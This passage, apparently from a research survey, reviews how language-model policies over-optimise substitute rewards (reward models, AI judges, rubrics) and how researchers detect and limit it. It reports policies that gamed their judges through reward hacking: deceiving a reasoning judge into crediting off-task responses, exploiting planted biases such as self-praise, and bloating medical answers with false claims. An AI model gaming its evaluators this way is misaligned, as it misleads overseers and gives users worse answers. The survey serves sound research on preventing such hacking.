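| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references | 30.0 | 53.2 | 42.3 | 47.5 |
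| GRPO, reward model | 32.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| GRPO, rubric and AI judge | 31.6 | 52.7 | 43.9 | 49.5 |
| GRPO, keywords and style checks | 33.6 | 54.9 | 47.8 | 54.6 |

Keywords and style checks scored highest on all four tests, but they beat the reward model by about one point on the chat benchmarks and about five on the instruction-following tests. Fine-tuning on the references did nearly as well on Arena-Hard. Rubrics and the reward model scored about the same.

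### What changes in dialogue

Most of these experiments used expert questions or detailed instructions. HealthBench consists of conversations, but the physicians who wrote its criteria could draw on professional standards. Gunjal and colleagues list dialogue among the areas where their method still needs testing. On general chat benchmarks, rubrics did not beat a good reward model in the offline checklist experiment or in the online experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

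Reference answers have the more basic limitation, because there is no single right reply to the grieving user. If the reference is a draft of the speech, reasoning that concludes "ask about the father first" makes the reference less probable and gets a lower reward, even if asking would have been kinder. A moving speech about fishing trips gets few keyword points if the reference describes a garden. Several references help, but they can't cover every good speech. Xu and colleagues say that DRO does not apply to tasks such as creative writing when no reference exists.

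Reference answers should be more useful for the parts of a conversation where good responses share the same content, such as explaining how to register a death. They may also do less harm when the trainer compares only key facts and ignores the wording.

Two replies with no sentence in common can both get full marks from a rubric, because it describes qualities rather than a particular text. But somebody has to choose the criteria and weights. In medicine, the weights hardly mattered, perhaps because a good answer tends to meet most of the criteria. In dialogue, criteria often conflict, and then the weights determine which kind of reply the policy learns.

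Suppose two replies to the grieving user differ only in that one offers a first line and the other asks about the father. Under the rubric above, the first reply scores 3 points more, so its reward is 3/14 higher. If the reference policy gives each reply half the time, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective with β = 0.1 offers the line about 90% of the time. If the rubric awarded those 3 points for the question instead, the best policy would ask about the father about 90% of the time.

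A reward model encodes the same kind of choice in its weights, where nobody can read it. People can read a rubric, object to it and change it. They can also make a criterion conditional, for example by rewarding a draft if the user asked for one and a clarifying question if it was unclear whether they wanted one.

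## What goes wrong when a model trains online against a substitute reward?

Training online against a reward model, an AI judge or a rubric usually improves a policy's responses at first. If training goes on long enough, the score often keeps rising while the responses get worse. This is called over-optimisation. The scorer may give a response credit it hasn't earned, or it may correctly apply criteria that leave out something important. Better judges greatly reduce the first problem but don't solve the second. The fixes researchers tested in 2026 help with both, but mostly by limiting the damage.

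### The law of over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of the responses throughout training, which would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each proxy with PPO and scored its responses with the gold model, without using those scores in training.

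The gold score rose, peaked and fell. It closely followed the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient in the training objective. The slope of R with respect to d is α − β log d − β, so R peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

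For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.3. The gold score peaks near d = 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106, with a gain of 3.1. Further training lowers the score, and by d = 28 the entire gain is lost. With a slightly better proxy, where β = 0.25, the peak would come near d = 20.1 with a gain of 5.0, so the policy could move almost twice as far before it started to get worse.

In the experiments, α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β was smaller for larger ones. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data quantity, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes this gap.

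Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from that point sooner, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, trainers who can tell when to stop could drop the penalty and end training early instead.

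Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the variance of the true quality. Each extra point of proxy score then brings 0.75 points of real improvement on average, so the policy improves less than its proxy score does, but it never gets worse. A falling gold score points to another kind of error, such as the learnable errors in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

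### Offline training over-optimises too

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in offline DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on stored comparisons of summaries, using DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each loss and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

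As the constraint loosened, the win rate rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, the largest model usually performed best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The formula from the earlier study fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the results support a rise and fall more than that particular formula.

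The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so with IPO. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. A developer could not detect it from the usual training statistics, because neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs reliably showed which version of a model wrote better summaries.

Offline training probably goes wrong for a different reason than online training. Offline, a policy can drift towards responses that nobody judged, as in the three-response example from Xu and colleagues, while online it drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. Developers who choose offline training to avoid reward hacking still need to decide when to stop training.

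### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether an AI judge that reasons in writing before it gives a score is harder to exploit than one that answers immediately. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to predict its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. They then trained three small policies against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

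Every policy trained with an immediate-answer judge ended in severe reward hacking, whether the judge had 1.7 billion parameters or 14 billion. Most of these policies eventually got a perfect 9 from the judge they trained with, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger training judge delayed this fall and raised the peak gold score. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the training judge rubrics written by the gold judge prevented the reward hacking, even though the rubrics raised the agreement between the two judges from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100.

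With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the responses, they found that a policy had learned to deceive the judge into giving high scores to responses that did not do what the user had asked. By the measure that Gao and colleagues used, this training would still count as a complete success. The deception was consistent across the 100 examples the researchers inspected, and the gold judge failed to detect it even after they rewrote its instructions to target it.

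The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. With GPT-4.1 judging Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. The other two policies scored lower than the Llama policy. An AI judge's score is weak evidence of improvement until somebody has read the responses, though this result doesn't show that online training's gains on such benchmarks are fake.

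The reasoning judges may have worked so well partly because they were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone led to ordinary reward hacking, although the 4-billion-parameter one agreed with the gold judge almost as closely as the one trained on its reasoning (85.1 against 85.9). A judge that learns from another's reasoning may also learn to make the same mistakes, so the same responses would fool both.

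### Errors in marking

With a rubric, researchers can see which criteria the unearned credit comes from. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also marked the responses, but only for evaluation. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

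Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started crediting and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected. If the newly credited criteria were worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejected criteria worth 13, the share would be 65%.

| Judge used in training | New credit the panel rejected, medicine | New credit the panel rejected, science |
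|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies did not behave better. With the weak judge, the medical rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

These figures cover only new credit, so the rate can rise partly because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge did eventually get worse. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

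The researchers sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a multi-part criterion. For example, if a criterion for the funeral speech asked the response to mention the father and offer a first line, a judge might give full credit to a response that only mentioned him. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the response had implied or left out, and in the remaining 29% it accepted something merely on a related topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

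The panel can be wrong too. When the researchers compared the AI judges with medical experts, each panel member scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement (macro-F1). The strong training judge also scored 80, and the weak one scored 76. Training against these two judges gave very different results, although their scores on stored responses were four points apart.

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled ten responses to each prompt, and measured how much less probable those responses became without the rubric in the prompt. The difference per token shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubrics' criteria without seeing them. With the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores,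 while the training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at this signal would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with up to 1.8% for choosing the version with the highest training reward.

### Omissions in the rubric

Even a perfect judge can reward a bad response if the rubric doesn't cover its flaw. A reply to the grieving user could earn every point on the earlier rubric even if its first line describes a fishing trip the model made up.

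Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy they had trained with the strong judge. When a panel of three judge models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. They rated both policies' responses on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | After training |
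|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's responses were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a list, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be bloated, misleading or false. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell slightly. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not retrain the policy on a more balanced rubric.

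Better marking still helped. With the weak judge, the fall in overall quality was more than twice as large.

The prompt for the judges without a rubric asked them to rate conciseness and count false claims, so it penalised faults that the rubric ignored. No doctors compared the two sets of answers, and some patients might prefer the longer ones. Still, the result casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported, because about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to criteria that reward including content.

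### How a policy finds a bias

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases and nobody knows the true quality of a response, so it is hard to tell when hacking began or why. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they plant one known bias. One judge scores the response against its rubric. A second checks for a particular feature and gives a bonus of 0.5 if the response has it. The researchers can track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

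The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction following and on medical questions, testing four reward biases that favoured particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and bias. To explain when it appeared, they compared how common each favoured feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 training steps. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the feature was more common in good responses.

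| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Medical questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Set format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking started later when the feature the judge favored was associated with worse responses, probably because the unbiased part of the reward discouraged those responses. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a biased judge can look safe in a short trial. Self-praise, for example, did not become common until after step 450.

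Once hacking started, it usually spread quickly. The set format was the exception, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When the researchers asked the model for each feature, it produced the set format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

Self-praise did the most damage. The medical policy trained with a planted self-praise bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without one and 42.8 for the original model. Such damage might not show up on a general chat benchmark. The instruction-following policy that learned self-praise scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the original model, but its score on a test of precise instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7.

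Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for hacking without seeing the separate scores. Its best version identified when hacking began to within 20 steps on average. All six runs in that comparison contained hacking, so we can't use them to measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run had only one planted bias, and a real judge may have many.

### Dropping criteria at random

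A policy can exploit a criterion most easily when satisfying it earns the same reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) therefore leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A habit that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening with a bulleted list, is then rewarded only at the steps that keep that criterion.

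GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, checked them every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The science policy's score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak. The next table gives Claude's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

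| Policy size | Medicine: no dropout | Medicine: 30% | Medicine: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline more than it raised the peak. With 50% dropout, the largest science policy still fell by 16 points. On medicine, the largest policy without dropout was better at its peak than the dropout policies were late in training, so stopping at step 240 would have worked at least as well as dropout. But dropout doesn't require a better judge or some other signal to determine when to stop. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

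The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from one run. The researchers did run the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. The run in the table scored 26.2, three points above training without dropout, but the other scored 23.1, which is no improvement. The science gains are larger, so they are harder to attribute to chance.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. This added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the late-training scores. The 2.8-point gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and it shrinks to less than one point when the two runs of each method are averaged.

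### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a response offset its most important mistake with easy extras. A policy trained on such a sum answered a message about a baby's fever with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that doctors had written for the case.

Protocol-level rubrics, the proposed fix, sort the criteria into two to five groups. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. On the earlier rubric for the grieving user, a reply that lectured but met every other criterion earned 10/14, while one that only responded to the death and avoided lecturing earned 9/14. If responding to the death and avoiding lecturing form one group worth 9 points, and the first line and word limit form another worth 5, the lecturing reply drops to 5/14 and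 the other keeps its 9/14.

Before training, a language model writes one description for each group and names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B with two measures, both scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

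| Medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate marks | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of separate marks, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered a little under 40% of the lost appropriateness and had the highest coverage, but the policy still ended well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Points still add up across groups, so extra material can still raise the reward. Asking the judge for one overall mark, a much simpler method, did just as well, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier finding that overall marks worked better than sums. Shorter responses alone barely helped, and a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to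 stop the policy from learning.

Fine-tuning the same model on stored responses to the medical prompts raised appropriateness to 66.3, higher than any of the online methods, and matched the coverage of protocol-level rubrics. Online training against a flawed reward can therefore be worse than offline training on good examples. However, fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on a medical exam from 65.2% to 59.5%, whereas protocol-level rubrics left it unchanged.

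The problem was milder for dialogue and absent for creative writing. With summed marks, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two AI judges without rubrics also preferred the trained dialogue and writing policies to the original model. One possible reason is that medical rubrics gave high marks for merely naming an item, while writing rubrics gave almost none. The judges' preferences should be treated with some caution because in science one judge preferred the original model in about 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%.

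Using protocol-level rubrics instead of summed marks raised the Arena-Hard score for dialogue from 17.3 to 18.6. The researchers tested only single replies, so the results don't cover conversations in which the model should first ask a question.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for a rubric's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI agent to write a bad response that meets every criterion. If a separate quality judge confirms that the response has a serious defect, another agent revises the rubric to catch it. A reviewer then checks that the revision preserves the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without a revision.

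For example, if a question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only the name, a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds a check on the other facts. The method also makes vague criteria more specific. If a rubric requires only a definition of a concept, a wrong definition can get full marks, so the revised criterion specifies what the definition must say.

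On nine sets of response pairs in which one response was known to be better, RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models.

Those results support using the method, but they don't directly measure how much reward hacking it prevents. Accuracy on stored pairs has been a poor guide to how well a judge works in training, and the benchmark results don't separate reduced hacking from other ways a better rubric might help. The agents that attack, repair and review the rubric all use the same language model by default, so they may overlook the same defects. They also finish before training starts, whereas the biases that did the most damage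 in CHERRL appeared only after hundreds of updates. Catching those biases would require new judgements of the policy's outputs at that stage.

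## What must online training do to keep a subjective reward accurate?

Online training moves a policy towards responses unlike those its reward model or judge learned from, and nobody has tested the reward's accuracy on these new responses. To keep the reward accurate, developers need fresh judgements of the policy's current responses, a way to notice when higher scores stop meaning better responses, and a practical way to correct the reward. They also need to keep the responses varied, or there will be little difference between them to judge. This takes far fewer judgements than scoring every response, although recent experiments mostly use AI models in place of human experts.

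### Anthropic's weekly updates

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. These choices supplied the comparisons for RLHF.

Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their replies scored near the top of the harmlessness range, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. For the harmlessness data, workers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a sensitive message looks like. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this as a general problem, in which a reward model becomes unreliable at high scores because it learns from the starting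 model's outputs, which mostly deserve low ones.

To keep its reward model accurate, Anthropic retrained both the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, workers compared responses from the latest policies, and the team trained a new reward model on the old and new comparisons together, then trained a new policy against it. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 older ones. The final reward model picked the response workers preferred in 74% of pairs from the original assistant but only 67% of pairs from the newest policies, so the newer, better responses were harder to tell apart.

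In a controlled test, the team trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of the original assistant's responses. They trained a second using the same number of comparisons, split evenly among responses from the original assistant, a version that picked the best of several samples, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The same number of comparisons was therefore more useful when some covered newer responses, though only a third came from the weekly policies.

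### An AI judge at every step

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) gets fresh judgements at every training step with OAIF, the method from the first section in which another language model picks the better of two new responses for DPO. Here the judge is larger than the policy and compares each pair in both orders. The researchers thought that getting these judgements from people would be prohibitively expensive. They also decided against a reward model, because one trained on stored comparisons would be scoring responses unlike those in its training data.

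When human raters compared the resulting policies with offline DPO, they preferred the online policy's summaries 64% of the time and the offline policy's 8%, with the rest tied. For helpfulness, the figures were 59% and 20%. This is some of the best evidence that people, and not only AI judges, prefer the results of online training. But the offline policy learned from stored human preferences and the online one from a much larger model's choices, so the policies differed in their labeller as well as in the responses they were trained on. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes nearly all of the benefit of reinforcement learning from AI feedback to using a critic stronger than the model that wrote the fine-tuning examples.

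Developers can sometimes correct an AI judge just by editing its instructions. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and its responses were still better than the starting model's. But developers have to know what is wrong before they can write the instruction. Although the judge evaluates the current policy's responses, nobody checks its judgements against human opinion during training. The form of the judgement may also matter. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI's numerical scores agreed with people more often than its choices between two responses did.

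### Train, stop, ask an expert, update

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used a cheap judge to score every response and an expert to score a few. The policy trains against the judge until the expert's scores start to fall, and then training pauses. The expert writes critiques of current responses, and the researchers use the critiques to update the judge before training resumes.

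The experiments used two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on an AI alignment research proposal. In both, the judge started as a copy of the policy. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed critique and then giving a score out of 100.

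To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 judgements. The stories gained 39 points and the plans 18. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods achieved, and how many fewer expert judgements it used.

| How the judge changed | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
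|---|---|---|
| No change | 8% | 39% |
| New rubric in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on smaller batches of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on larger batches of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

To change the prompt, a strong model read ten graded responses and wrote a rubric explaining how the expert judged them. The researchers produced 20 rubrics for the stories and used the three that best matched the expert's grades. The first update helped, but later ones added little. For the research plans, the new rubrics did no better than leaving the judge unchanged, perhaps because Haiku was already a decent judge. Selecting responses for the expert to grade, such as those on which the judge's grades varied most, worked no better than picking them at random.

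Fine-tuning changed the judge's weights so that it learned to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. The smallest version for stories used 3,000 expert judgements before training and 1,500 more every 500 steps. The first batch had to be large because fine-tuning on only a few examples reduced the judge's agreement with the expert.

Training the judge on written feedback made the reward harder to exploit than training it on scores alone. When Ye and Benton trained a judge to predict only the expert's score, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps after every update, even though this judge had as many expert judgements as the largest fine-tuned version. Critiques without scores worked as well as critiques with them. The richer feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the judges trained on critiques also wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while the score-only judge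 gave a number immediately. Liu and colleagues had already found that judges that answer immediately are easier to exploit.

Over-optimisation was hard to reverse. After the story-writing policy had trained against a flawed judge, new prompts generally could not restore the judge's original level of agreement with the expert. Restarting the policy's training worked better. Judges that had learned from later policies' stories recovered the full gain in a fresh run, while the judge that had learned only from the starting model's stories did not. Anthropic also trained a new policy in each weekly round. Restarting requires another training run, but it avoids having to undo what the policy learned from the flawed judge.

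These results come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Claude both wrote the critiques and scored the final policies, and no person rated the stories or plans. Human experts might be less consistent than Claude, and a policy could learn to exploit Claude's biases without lowering its scores.

### Noticing over-optimisation in time

The direct way to detect over-optimisation is to have the expert score a small sample at intervals. In the prompting experiments, Ye and Benton collected 100 expert scores after every 50 training steps. If scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points across stories, the difference between two averages of 100 stories would have a standard error of about 2 points, so a check could detect a 5-point fall but would probably miss a 1-point one. Most of the expert judgements in those experiments were used for these checks and for choosing between rubrics.

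The researchers also tried to predict whether the next update would help. If an update raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, the change in the expert's average score is roughly

ΔJ ≈ η · E( A_judge(x, y) · R_expert(x, y) )

Here A_judge is the advantage computed from the judge's scores, R_expert is the expert's score and η is the size of the update. The four replies from the first section have advantages of −0.3, −0.1, 0.4 and 0. If the expert scores them 40, 50, 70 and 60, the average of A_judge × R_expert is 2.75, so the update should help. If the expert gives the third reply only 30, the average becomes −1.25, so the update should hurt.

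In practice, the prediction was too optimistic, usually showing an improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. One likely reason is that quality can collapse suddenly. In one run, the stories became much longer and began switching languages, and the expert's scores dropped sharply. A related measure, the correlation between the judge's and the expert's advantages, was useful for choosing between similar judges but took about 1,000 expert judgements to estimate well.

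A second reward model can help detect when the reward is becoming inaccurate, without new labels. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to train the policy gave higher scores. This method leaves each model with only half the data and cannot reveal errors that both halves contain. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, so both models could learn to reward them. The log-probability signal that Mahmoud and colleagues tested also needs no new labels, but it applies to rubrics.

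### What 8,000 judgements can buy

Suppose a developer can pay for 8,000 expert judgements of short stories, and reading a story and writing a critique takes ten minutes. The judgements would take about 1,330 hours, or nearly seven weeks for five full-time readers.

In Ye and Benton's story experiments, each training step produced eight stories for each of eight prompts, or 64 stories. If the readers judged every story, the budget would run out after 125 steps. A run of 2,000 steps would need 128,000 judgements, or more than ten working years. Even with five readers, scoring each step would take over two hours.

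With periodic updates, the same budget covers all 2,000 steps. The readers judge 3,000 stories before training and another 1,500 after each of steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500. That comes to 7,500, which leaves 500 for five separate checks of 100 stories each. Each update takes the five readers a little over a week. Checking 100 stories every 50 steps would take another 4,000 judgements, which is more than the budget allows, so the developer would have to rely partly on the judgements collected for the updates to see whether quality had fallen.

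In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) consider online human feedback usually infeasible for open-source developers with limited resources, so they use a reward model trained on public data instead. But developers can also have people judge only some of the outputs after training starts.

### Revising rubrics during training

People writing a rubric before training can't anticipate every fault the policy will develop. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during training. For each prompt, they pair eight of the current policy's responses with eight from either the starting model or the previous version of the policy. They use a language model, o3-mini, to find differences between the paired responses that the rubric doesn't cover and turn them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, it typically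 adds about eight criteria, and the reward for that training step uses both the old and new ones.

Comparing the policy's replies with the starting model's could reveal that the policy has started inventing fishing trips for the funeral speech. A new criterion might then require the speech to use only details the user supplied.

The researchers motivate this with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, but the rubric contains only some of them. If g_true and g_rubric are the average updates under the full and partial rewards, then

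‖ g_true − g_rubric ‖ ≤ G · Σ |w_missing|

where G measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its weights. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit on the error. The bound assumes that the new criterion really belongs to the true reward, however, so it gives no protection against a bad one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,500 everyday prompts, each with a rubric written by people.

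| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubrics only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria drawn from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

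Comparing responses worked better than examining them one at a time. The largest gain was 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, from 46.4 to 55.0, but it falls to 2.4 points after adjusting for length, so much of it may reflect longer responses. The gain on Arena-Hard is about four points. The method also adds eight comparisons per prompt at every step, and since the human rubrics averaged about ten criteria, it nearly doubles the number of criteria the judge has to mark.

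In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for information and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes a permanent set of criteria. At every training step, the same model reads the policy's reports and search results and proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful information that some reports include, while negative ones penalize bad habits such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score.

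To limit the amount of grading, the trainer drops any new criterion on which all the reports get the same mark and keeps those whose marks vary most. A criterion with identical marks has no effect on a GRPO update, but it might still be important. If no current report copies its sources, the trainer may drop the criterion against copying, and the language model then has to identify the problem again if copying returns.

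Training with changing rubrics gave an average score on three benchmarks up to two points higher than training with the initial rubrics alone, and the gap widened as training went on. Online training as a whole raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the changing rubrics account for a modest part of its benefit. A strong judge was not essential, since using Qwen3-8B both to write and apply the rubrics gave an average of 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 for GPT-4.1 models. The final run took 27,000 GPU-hours, compared with 136 for the fine-tuning before it.

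*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) uses "dynamic" to describe rubrics that differ between writing prompts but stay fixed throughout training. Such rubrics can't correct for faults that appear later in training.

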